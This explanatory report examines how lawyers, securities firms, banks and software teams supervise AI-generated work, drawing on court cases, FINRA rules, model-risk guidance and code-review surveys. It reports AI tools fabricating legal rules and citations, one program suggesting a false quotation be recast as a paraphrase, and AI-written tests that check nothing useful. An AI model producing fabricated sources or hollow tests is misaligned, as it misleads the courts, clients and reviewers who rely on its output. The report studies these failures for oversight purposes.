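Reeves was an experienced lawyer, so a supervisor who checked people's work according to their track record would have checked his very little. That approach is sensible when errors come from inexperience, but it works less well for false citations, which a senior lawyer can paste in as easily as a trainee can.

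Another American judge was more lenient. In *Smith v Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case described in ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, a lawyer blamed false citations on an associate and two recent graduates who had worked on the brief. The judge accepted that the lawyer was sorry and fined him $2,000. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics specialist, told the ABA Journal that he once worked for a lawyer who pulled every case from the library to check associates' work. Pera does not always go that far, but accepts that "it's my responsibility if I don't".

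### Why a supervisor may be more culpable

In November 2025 three English immigration judges decided the two cases in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. In one, an adviser had drafted the document himself and probably took a fake case from Google's AI search. When the judges asked Google the same question in slightly different words, it named different panels of judges as having heard the fake case.

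The other case concerned supervision. Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor and his firm's compliance officer, represented Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student who wanted to stay in Britain. Rasheed's brother, Waheed Malik, wrote twenty pages of legal grounds. Rasheed first described Malik as a trainee and later as a "very junior caseworker". Rasheed wrote a separate statement of facts but did not check the grounds, and he said that another employee had filled in the claim form and signed it in his name. Judge Blundell found four bad citations in the grounds. One was to his own decision, which the grounds misdescribed and attributed to the wrong court.

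The tribunal then tried to find out how many other clients were affected. Rasheed produced the spreadsheet meant to show who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for Munir's case. He thought his brother might have worked on two, three or four other cases. He also blamed an old template, which he said he had deleted and could not clearly identify. The tribunal referred him to the SRA.

The judges said it made no difference whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors, because the qualified lawyer in charge had to make sure someone checked the work. They added that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help a junior lawyer develop.

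That reason does not apply to software, because software has no career for a supervisor to neglect. Taken literally, the tribunal's ranking makes a partner whose associate used ChatGPT more culpable than a partner who used it herself, even though the second partner knew where the text came from. The ranking makes more sense as a warning against blaming juniors, as Rasheed had tried to do, than as a measure of how careless each lawyer was.

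The Upper Tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. The lawyer must now sign a statement of truth that every authority cited exists, can be found from its citation and supports the proposition it is cited for. A lawyer who signs when the authorities are false should ordinarily expect to be referred to the regulator. Searching a free database will show whether a case exists and whether the citation leads to it, but someone has to read the case to confirm that it supports the argument.

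The statement also depends on the right person signing it. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* describes a Birmingham case in which office staff filed an unfinished draft with two fake authorities and signed it with the initials of a solicitor who had not reviewed it. A colleague had written the draft, and the citations came from a research function in the firm's legal software. The judge called this "in substance a failure of management" and made the firm, Gordon & Thompson, pay the wasted costs. He did not refer the solicitor separately because he understood that the costs order would reach the SRA anyway.

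### A large firm with written AI rules

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, had an AI policy that covered the mistake its lawyers made. The policy warned that output could look believable and be entirely fabricated, and it told users to check facts. It also required a suitably qualified person to check AI-assisted client work "in the usual way".

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen describes the firm's review almost minute by minute, because the firm gave him 59 pages of a junior solicitor's exchanges with its AI system. The firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases when he moved to a new employer, and to release him from liability as a liquidator. Mullen asked what power he had to order the release.

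The junior solicitor, whom Mullen calls Lawyer A, asked an AI program the firm was piloting. It produced a false quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules that gave the court exactly the power it needed. The real rule deals with who may apply to replace an administrator. The output also included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but Lawyer A apparently never did.

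Lawyer A sent the supposed rule to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI. Poulton had once looked for such a power without finding one, but courts had granted these releases before, so she assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. Shortly after noon on 30 March 2026, Lawyer A sent a draft letter to Poulton and Steven Cottee, the supervising partner. Cottee replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go", assuming the quotation was accurate. An hour later, Poulton gave the letter only a cursory look before approving it, because Cottee had already checked it.

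Lawyer A was still asking the program where the quotation came from, and again received advice to check the source or, failing that, to present the words in the letter as a paraphrase. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left in the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm without telling either supervisor about the doubt about the quotation. Mullen looked up the rule and saw that the quotation was false.

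The firm's second letter was worse in some ways. Lawyer A told Poulton that the wording was a summary. Poulton thought it was based on real research and told Lawyer A to explain that it was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted Poulton's message into the program, which supplied provisions to stand for X, Y and Z. Poulton checked that the letter described those provisions accurately. She was confused about why it mentioned rule 12.37(5), but she approved it without sending it to Cottee.

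Mullen publicly admonished Cottee, Poulton and the firm. He did not start contempt proceedings against anyone, and he left further investigation to the SRA, to which the firm had already reported itself. Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs its former clients had incurred. Mullen thought an honest explanation and apology in the second letter might have ended the matter, apart from those costs.

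The firm's rules failed despite warnings about hallucinations. Two experienced lawyers checked the first letter in roughly their usual way, trusting a qualified solicitor to quote a rule correctly. Mullen accepted that they might have expected this of a solicitor. Poulton also gave the letter less attention because Cottee had seen it, so the second review added almost nothing to the first. Requiring Lawyer A to say that the text came from AI, and to attach the page from the legislation website, would have been more useful than another warning.

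### What the counts can show

On 17 August 2026 the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. The notice says that supervisors may be in breach of their duties if false citations reach a court "without adequate review and/or supervision", and that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence. Firms that disregard the notice risk disciplinary action.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, some from senior judges and some from solicitors reporting themselves, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. The Law Gazette says that the reports also concern supervision and confidentiality, and that several investigations are still open, so the total is not a count of proven false citations.

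Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI hallucinations covers many countries and had passed 500 cases by late 2025, with more added since. Many of those cases involve people who represented themselves, so no law firm's supervision could have prevented their errors.

Neither count gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many court documents lawyers prepared with AI, including those with no errors and those whose errors a colleague caught. The Upper Tribunal noticed a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in late 2025, but more lawyers may have been using AI, or judges may have been looking harder. Checking could even have improved while the number of reported cases rose.

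Chance also plays a large part in which errors come to light. Judge Blundell recognised his own decision. In Mullen's case there was no opponent to spot the mistake, but Mullen happened to know the insolvency rules well. A false citation on a less familiar point, in an uncontested application, could easily go unnoticed.

The counts show that the problem persisted after regulators had published plenty of guidance, and that it affects large firms as well as small ones. They also help readers find judgments that describe how the errors happened, and those details are more useful than the totals to anyone designing a review process.

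### Checks not made and checks that take longer

A false citation is one of the easiest errors to find in legal work. Sharp pointed out that Forey could have searched the National Archives' free website. The program Lawyer A was using estimated that checking the rule would take a few minutes. In all these cases, someone could have found the error by looking up the source, but nobody responsible for the document did so before filing. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of how well lawyers detect errors when they do check.

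The lawyers' reasons for skipping the check used to be fairly good. Before generative AI, a junior might misread a case or miscopy its number, but an invented case usually meant that somebody was lying. Sharp mentions a barrister who was jailed for twelve months for deliberately causing another person to put a fake authority before a court, with no AI involved. Few supervisors thought every draft worth checking for that kind of fraud. AI has made invented cases an ordinary accident, and firms can respond by looking up every citation.

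Misreadings of real cases are much harder to find. A reviewer has to read the judgment, check whether the quoted passage was essential to the decision, and find out whether a later court overruled it. An argument may also leave out a case that defeats it, and checking the listed citations will not reveal this. Poulton's check of the second letter at Pinsent Masons is a small example, because the letter relied on real provisions this time, but they still did not explain the first letter.

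Checking that cited cases exist also takes much less time than reading them. Suppose the partner's associate has cited forty cases in a brief due in eight hours. If she needs two minutes to find each case and half an hour to read it, she can confirm that they all exist in 80 minutes, but reading them all would take 20 hours.

Court cases on AI errors probably underrepresent misreadings for the same reason. A judge who cannot find a case has a clear reason to demand an explanation. If the case is real but the lawyer has stretched its meaning, the judge may just reject the argument, as judges did long before AI. The judicial assistant in Al-Haroun's case found many real authorities that did not support his arguments, but the list was so damning because eighteen others were fake. A fall in reported fake citations would suggest that more lawyers were searching databases to confirm that cases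 exist, but it would not show whether they were reading them.

### Whether the lawyer is a moral crumple zone

Some people think it is unfair to blame a lawyer for a machine's errors. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, developed a general version of this concern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

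One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Investigators found that the crew had made serious errors. Elish argued that blaming the pilots hid automation's role, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

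The obvious reply is that a lawyer, unlike a pilot with a few minutes to save an aircraft, can check a document before signing it or refuse to sign. This reply is convincing for false citations. Lawyer A had ten days between the court's question and the first letter. The supervisors needed only a website and the rule number, not an understanding of how language models work, to see that the rule's text was different.

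The English courts have also been more careful about blame than Elish's idea would predict. Hussain sent the misleading email in *Ayinde*, but the judges cleared her because she had no authority over its content. The Birmingham judge held the firm responsible instead of the solicitor whose initials were on the document. In both cases the courts asked who could have prevented the error.

The reply also holds for misreadings if the lawyer has enough time and knowledge to read the cases. A lawyer who cites three authorities and signs the Upper Tribunal's statement of truth can fairly be expected to have read all three. The reply weakens as the work grows and the errors get harder to see. The partner with forty cases could still refuse to sign, but her client might miss the deadline. An associate who refused might damage her career, and she probably did not choose the deadline, the staffing or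 the AI system.

Even a diligent reader is unlikely to catch some errors. If an AI system summarises ten thousand documents and omits the one that matters, the lawyer may find nothing wrong with the summary unless she repeats much of the search herself. She could refuse to rely on such summaries, but in many firms managers decide whether lawyers use AI for that work and how many hours the client will pay for. If managers allow too little time for checking and then blame the lawyer who signed, she is in the position Elish describes.

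## Compliance approval in securities firms and banks

In the false-citation cases, courts mostly asked which lawyer should have checked the citations. American securities regulation first places duties on the firm, which must design a system of supervision, put it in writing and keep proof that people followed it. FINRA sets the rules for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, and two of its rules govern how a firm checks what it tells investors. Rule 3110 covers supervision in general, and Rule 2210 covers communications with the public and includes a strict form of sign-off.

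### How a securities firm supervises

Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Like the ABA's "reasonable efforts" standard, this does not require firms to guarantee compliance. The firm must also have written procedures. According to FINRA's *Supervision*, an overview of the rules, these should name the individuals responsible for each review and describe what they do. Mondaq's *FINRA Rule 3110 Explained* notes that the procedures must also state how often reviews take place and cover how supervisors are themselves supervised. An examiner can then ask whether the named person did the review on schedule.

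FINRA's rule *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written communications by audience. A retail communication is one that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors in the same period. Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, such as government bodies and large pension plans. Everyone else counts as a retail investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm.

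A principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. The main exceptions are posts on interactive online forums and texts that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise these like correspondence, which they can review after sending it, using a risk-based approach. The procedures for correspondence must identify complaints, customers' instructions and matters involving their money or securities. The firm must also train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal to conduct the correspondence reviews and document them in writing.

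Communications in every category must be fair and balanced, and they may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims or omit a material fact if the omission would mislead. Firms generally may not predict performance. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve FINRA's rule changes, allowed a further exception for projections aimed at suitable investors. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* reports that firms using the exception must record the source of each projection.

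For a retail communication, the firm keeps a copy, the dates of first and last use, the source of any statistical table or chart, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it before use, the firm records who prepared or distributed it. The study site Open Exam Prep gives the retention period as three years, with the records easily accessible for two of them.

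The threshold of 25 investors is a rough guide to how much harm a message can do. An email to one retired client can persuade her to move all her savings, and no principal has to review it before it is sent.

### What a principal's approval misses

Firms file some retail communications with FINRA, whose staff read them and tell the firm whether they comply. For its first year, a new firm must file anything it publishes widely at least 10 business days before first use. Established firms file material on mutual funds and certain other products, mostly within 10 business days after first use. A qualified principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so FINRA's findings are a rare measure of the problems that principals miss.

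FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that, from 2023 to 2025, staff found noncompliance in 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use and 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use. New firms explain most of the difference. They made 1,295 of the filings before first use, and 889 of those (69%) were noncompliant, which is about four-fifths of all the noncompliant filings in that group. A principal's approval seems to be a much less reliable sign of compliance at a firm that is still learning the rule.

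"Noncompliant" covers technical faults as well as misleading claims. FINRA has no count of the drafts that principals corrected or refused, so approval may prevent far more errors than it misses. Firms had to file these communications because of the product or the firm's inexperience, so they are not typical of everything firms publish. Even so, one in ten of the later filings had some fault, so approval does not guarantee clean text.

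In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after first use, down from 38 in 2023. At that pace, an advertisement filed on the last permitted day could run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA that it was misleading.

### An advertisement, an email and a chatbot

In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), FINRA reminded firms that these rules still apply when they use generative AI. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. How well the existing checks work depends on what the AI produces.

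If a marketing team uses AI to draft a bond fund advertisement that will reach more than 25 retail investors, a principal must approve it. Approval works well here because the text is finished before anyone outside the firm sees it, and reviewing it takes no longer for an audience of 100,000 than for one of 100. The record-keeping duty also helps, because a principal who asks for the source of each chart and return figure should discover any that the AI invented, provided she opens the source rather than trusting a figure because it looks plausible.

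Approval becomes harder if the team asks for 300 versions of the advertisement, each for a different kind of customer. A principal can read 300 short texts, but she will probably read the last hundred less carefully than the first. If the AI writes a separate version for every customer, it is unclear whether the firm has published one retail communication or sent thousands of items of correspondence.

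If a broker asks AI to draft an email explaining to one client why her portfolio fell, the email is correspondence. The broker reads and sends it, and a principal may read it later if the firm's procedures select it. Sampling suits this work reasonably well because the broker knows the client and has already read the email. The firm can also select by risk, sampling more of the emails that mention a complaint, a transfer of money or a product the broker has not sold before.

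The broker's use of the tool affects what the principal can learn from the sample. If he used to write 20 emails a day and now sends 80, he may be reading each one less closely. A principal who still reads the same number sees a quarter of the share she used to see, and she can't rely on the broker's good record from before he had the tool. If she finds an error that came from the AI, she should also look for it in other brokers' emails, which she can do only if the firm has recorded which emails the AI drafted. If an email recommends an investment to a retail customer, the firm must also meet the SEC's separate rule on acting in the customer's best interest, and a review after sending may come too late if the customer has already bought the investment.

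A chatbot that answers clients live is much harder to fit into the rules. Since May 2024 FINRA has told firms that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. An answer to one client looks like correspondence, but it looks like a retail communication if the chatbot gives it to 26 retail investors in 30 days. If that answer promotes a fund, a principal should have approved it before the first investor saw it, though the firm cannot know in advance which answers will need this approval.

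A principal could not approve every chatbot answer before it is sent. If 3,000 clients use the chatbot in a day and each gets four answers, reviewing them at one minute each would take 200 hours. Treating the answers as correspondence would let the principal review a sample afterwards, but no broker would read each answer before it went out, as a broker does with an email. The client would be the first person to read it, and would be less likely than a broker or principal to notice an error.

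| Product | Category under Rule 2210 | First human reader | What the principal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted advertisement | Retail communication | Marketing staff | The final text, before use |
| AI-drafted email to one client | Correspondence | The broker who sends it | A selection of emails, usually after sending |
| Live chatbot | Depends on the answer and its audience | The client | The system before launch, then a selection of answers |

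### Approving a system instead of a text

For the chatbot, the firm has to approve and test the system that writes the answers. Before launch, the firm decides which questions the chatbot may answer, what material it may draw on and which questions it must pass to a person. Staff then test it on questions whose answers they know, which should include some that could lead it to promise a return or recommend a product. A principal decides whether the results are good enough, and staff keep reading a selection of real conversations after launch.

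FINRA suggests much of this in the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report. It proposes a formal approval process involving business and technology experts, and tests of privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. After launch, firms might monitor prompts and answers, with people regularly checking them for errors and bias. Staff could use the suggested logs to trace a faulty answer, and a record of the model version to identify other clients who might have received answers with the same fault. The version record would also show when the firm's tests were out of date, since good results from one model are weak evidence about its replacement.

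These are all things that firms "may want to consider". FINRA also reports that its firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, so many firms have probably not yet supervised a chatbot of this kind.

A principal reads an advertisement before approving it, but when she approves a chatbot, she is predicting the quality of answers that nobody has read, including answers to questions that nobody thought to test. She can reasonably conclude that errors will be rare, but not that there will be none.

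FINRA Rule 2210 bans false and misleading statements in every communication, with no exception for rare errors. If a chatbot gives 12,000 answers a day and is right 99.9% of the time, 12 answers a day will be wrong. The duty to supervise is looser, since it requires only that the supervisory system be reasonably designed. A firm could therefore test its chatbot thoroughly, supervise it reasonably and still break Rule 2210 several times a day. The firm has to decide what error rate it can accept, and FINRA gives no figure.

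### FINRA's proposal to drop compulsory approval

On 9 July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve most retail communications before use. Each firm would write procedures specifying which categories need prior approval, and could still require it for all of them. FINRA lists eight factors for firms to weigh, including how complex the product is, whether the text recommends or promotes something, whether it contains performance figures and how the firm will distribute it. Firms that chose not to review everything in advance would have to train staff, monitor what they published and keep evidence of both.

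Social media and AI are both reasons for the change. FINRA acknowledges that firms have trouble applying the approval requirement to AI-generated text, partly because the standard depends on what the text contains and how widely it is distributed. The speed and volume of AI output add to the difficulty. Some commenters also want to use AI to review or approve communications, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that a principal must approve each one. FINRA accepts AI as part of a supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors it.

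One of the eight factors is the preparer's qualifications and experience, which applies awkwardly to software because it was designed for human authors. For AI-generated text, FINRA suggests that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Those matter, but the tool's error rate would be more informative, since a well-qualified person can oversee an unreliable tool. FINRA doesn't list the error rate separately, but firms could consider it under another factor, the history of problems with particular "products, services or methods".

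FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, although it admits that some communications would get less oversight. Its filing data cannot test this expectation because they show how many faults remain after a principal's approval, but not how many there would be without it. FINRA asked commenters for evidence. Corso (2026) reports in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators replied by urging it to watch AI and social media communications more closely.

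Comments on FINRA's proposal to change Rule 2210 closed on 11 September. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* explains that FINRA must file any amendment with the SEC and get its approval before it takes effect. Until then, a principal must approve an AI-drafted advertisement before use. Mondaq also notes that the proposal would give firms no safe harbour for communications they judged low-risk. If one turned out to be misleading, FINRA could question both the text and the firm's decision not to read it first.

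### How banks approve models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. Nobody could check each estimate by hand, so banks have long approved the models themselves. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which keeps most of the earlier principles but gives less detail, according to IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*.

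The Federal Reserve's current text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing, with enough information about each to understand its risks. The bank ranks models by materiality, which depends on what a model is for and how much business relies on it. A model that sets lending terms for a large portfolio deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for office supplies.

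Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default. A validator questions its assumptions and data, and may test it on loans its developers did not use to build it. Later, the bank compares the prediction with what happened. If 5% of the borrowers default, it may need to adjust or replace the model. The bank keeps monitoring because a model that worked in one market may fail in another. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use and watch it more closely.

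"Effective challenge" is the part of this practice most worth borrowing. The Federal Reserve uses the term for critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a model's weaknesses, are independent enough to point them out and have enough standing to get the model changed. A junior compliance officer reviewing a chatbot that the head of sales has already announced may be able to find its weaknesses but lack the standing to get it changed. The two supervisors at Pinsent Masons had the standing to stop a letter, but neither treated looking for faults in it as their job.

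An inventory would also help with errors shared across models or products. The guidance asks banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. A securities firm might use one language model to draft its advertisements, write its brokers' emails and run its chatbot. Three supervisors could each approve one of these uses without knowing that the other two depend on the same model.

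Other parts transfer less easily. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but most of a chatbot's answers have no later outcome to check them against, so someone has to read and judge them. Reviewers therefore still have to read individual texts after the system is approved, although each text they read is now also evidence about thousands of others. Systems bought from suppliers are also harder to check. The Federal Reserve recognises that a bank may never see a supplier's code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and check its performance. A firm that rents a language model can test its answers, but may have to rely on the supplier's word for much of the rest.

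### Whether the bank guidance covers generative AI

The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote that excludes them adds that a bank's risk management should still guide how it controls any tool the guidance leaves out. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also lists a narrower definition of "model" among the changes.

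Two opinion articles in American Banker disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to work out many of AI's problems themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations about managing risk still apply and that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework.

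Examiners acted more in line with the second view. In June 2026, two months after the exclusion, they were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to say whether they could shut systems down. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners were also asking how banks limit and audit AI agents. A bank could therefore face questions based on guidance that did not formally apply to the system being examined.

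The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The document calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from the previous month. Its 16 components include extensions of model risk management, testing and independent challenge. Its main principle is that controls should tighten as the consequences of failure grow, not as the technology becomes more advanced. A simple program that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

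National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it. Under Rule 2210, a securities firm would have to record the approver's name and the date of approval.

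### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, similarly argues that examiners already have the tools they need. Technology-neutral rules deny firms the excuse that software wrote the advertisement, and they still apply when the software changes. The bank guidance shows the risk of singling out generative AI, which left it without guidance of its own for more than six months.

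The objection is that these rules make a firm responsible without defining adequate review. "Reasonably designed" does not specify how many test questions a chatbot should pass, how often to repeat the tests or how many conversations a compliance officer should read. She may learn the answer only when an examiner decides that she did too little. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that SEC examiners plan to judge firms' use of AI against the firms' existing compliance and supervisory duties. Many firms are poorly prepared for that, since few have clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw's *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026).

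Rule 2210 is also not entirely neutral between human and machine writing, although it never mentions who or what writes a text. Requiring approval before use makes sense only if someone finishes the text before the audience sees it and people write slowly enough for a principal to keep up. FINRA effectively concedes this in its proposal. The proposed rule would suit a chatbot much better, but it would also replace a clear instruction with a judgement about risk, so firms would know even less about how much review is enough.

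Regulators can give more detailed guidance without setting one number for every firm. According to Dechert (2026), new guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives examples of good and poor practice in using AI. The SRA similarly uses fictional law firms to show what it would reject. FINRA could describe a chatbot test that it considers adequate for a small broker and one that it considers inadequate.

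FINRA could also collect better evidence. When a firm files a communication, it must name the principal who approved it, but Rule 2210 does not require the firm to disclose whether AI drafted the text. If firms disclosed this, FINRA could compare how many faults remain in AI-drafted and human-drafted communications after a principal has approved them.

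## Peer review of code

Software teams have some of the evidence that FINRA lacks, because their code-sharing systems record who proposed, commented on and approved each change. Some companies also label AI-written changes. Researchers can use these records to study what happens to peer review when AI writes much of the code.

### From submission to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders over £50. She writes the change in a separate copy of the program, so customers don't see it, and opens a pull request. This contains her description of the change and a diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. She picks a reviewer, or the team's software suggests one. He asks what happens when a discount code brings a £55 order down to £48. She hadn't thought of that, so she corrects the code, and he approves it. She then merges it into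 the main program, and the team releases it to customers.

The reviewer found a defect, and finding defects is the best-known aim of code review. He might also have improved the code by suggesting a simpler way to write it. He now knows how the delivery rules work, so two people can repair them, and he shares some ownership of the code because he accepted it.

Reviewers achieve some of these aims more reliably than others. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which Microsoft developers gave finding defects as a main reason for review, but commented mostly on style, small improvements and what the author had intended. In 2015 Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that Microsoft's reviews seldom caught deep logic errors and were more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

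Code review began as a much more formal process. In 1976 Michael Fagan described inspections at IBM with six stages: planning, an overview, individual preparation, the inspection itself, rework and follow-up. Participants had set roles, such as moderator, and went through the code together in a meeting. Modern review dropped the meeting, so reviewers now read changes when they have time and write comments beside the code. Each review takes less organising, but teams review far more often. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments.

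### What automated tests add

Most teams also use software that runs automated tests on each pull request, a practice called continuous integration. In the delivery example, one test might place a £55 order and check that the delivery charge is zero. A large program can have thousands of these tests.

Software teams can run code to see whether it works, but law firms and securities firms cannot test their documents this way. A partner can look up whether a case exists, but she cannot test a brief's argument by running it. A software team can also revert a faulty change to restore the earlier code, although this does not undo any harm already done to customers.

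Tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the intended problem but introduced a fault in the way people almost always view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the change. Interviewees said that subtly wrong changes can pass every test, and that a reviewer may need to know the product well to see the damage they would do elsewhere.

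An AI agent can also write the tests for its own code. Some interviewees had seen AI-written tests that checked nothing useful. But in the same researchers' survey, 34% of respondents said that poorly tested changes had become more common since AI arrived, and 34% said they had become less common. Some interviewees suggested that AI had led authors to include tests where they would previously have included none.

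Reviewers do not treat passing tests as sufficient reason to accept a change, particularly when AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. If the tests had passed, 86% would probably accept a small cleanup written by a person without further explanation, and 74% would probably accept one written by AI. For changes to security code, the figures were 8% and 5%.

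The gap was widest for refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does. About 52% would accept a person's refactoring without more explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. This makes sense, because tests can only show that the tested behaviour has stayed the same, and the reviewer has to trust the author about the rest. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

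### Larger changes and authors who cannot explain them

Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account of what reviewing AI-written code is like. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed developers there in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. They do not name the company, though three of the four authors work at Microsoft.

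The survey asked how often reviewers encountered various problems and whether each had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI.

| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
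| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes have improved, probably because AI writes them too. But a good description does not mean the author understands the change. One interviewee said that when he asks authors why they did something, they answer that the AI did it and they left it that way. Another ended up coaching an author's AI through the author, who passed the comments on to it, but the AI still could not do the work properly.

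In peer review, two people normally read a code change, first its author and then a colleague. If the author has not read it, the reviewer is the first person to do so, and has to work out what the change is for as well as whether it is right. Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", meaning work the author has left for the reviewer.

In one survey, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About 61% said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were at least a minor issue, including 26% who called them a major problem.

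Among the same respondents, 65% were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague, and 51% if it was very large and the author had not split it up. About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same conditions whoever or whatever wrote the change.

A volunteer reviewer on an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, can reject work fairly easily. An employee may find it harder when her manager wants the feature released. One of Newman's interviewees complained that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and do not account for review time.

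AI has also changed what reviewers look for. In Newman's survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already fixed the small faults. Others no longer had time to read every line. Most respondents also thought review now offered fewer chances to mentor colleagues.

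These findings depend on what reviewers remember and choose to report, and nobody checked whether their reviews had in fact missed more defects. Only 9% of the people the researchers emailed gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of the table's questions about change over time. All the respondents worked for one company that gives its developers wide access to AI.

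Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated the same mistakes, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Most interviewees reviewed unusually large amounts of code, so they may be describing a burden that falls heavily on a few people.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized business software company instead of developers' recollections. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools.

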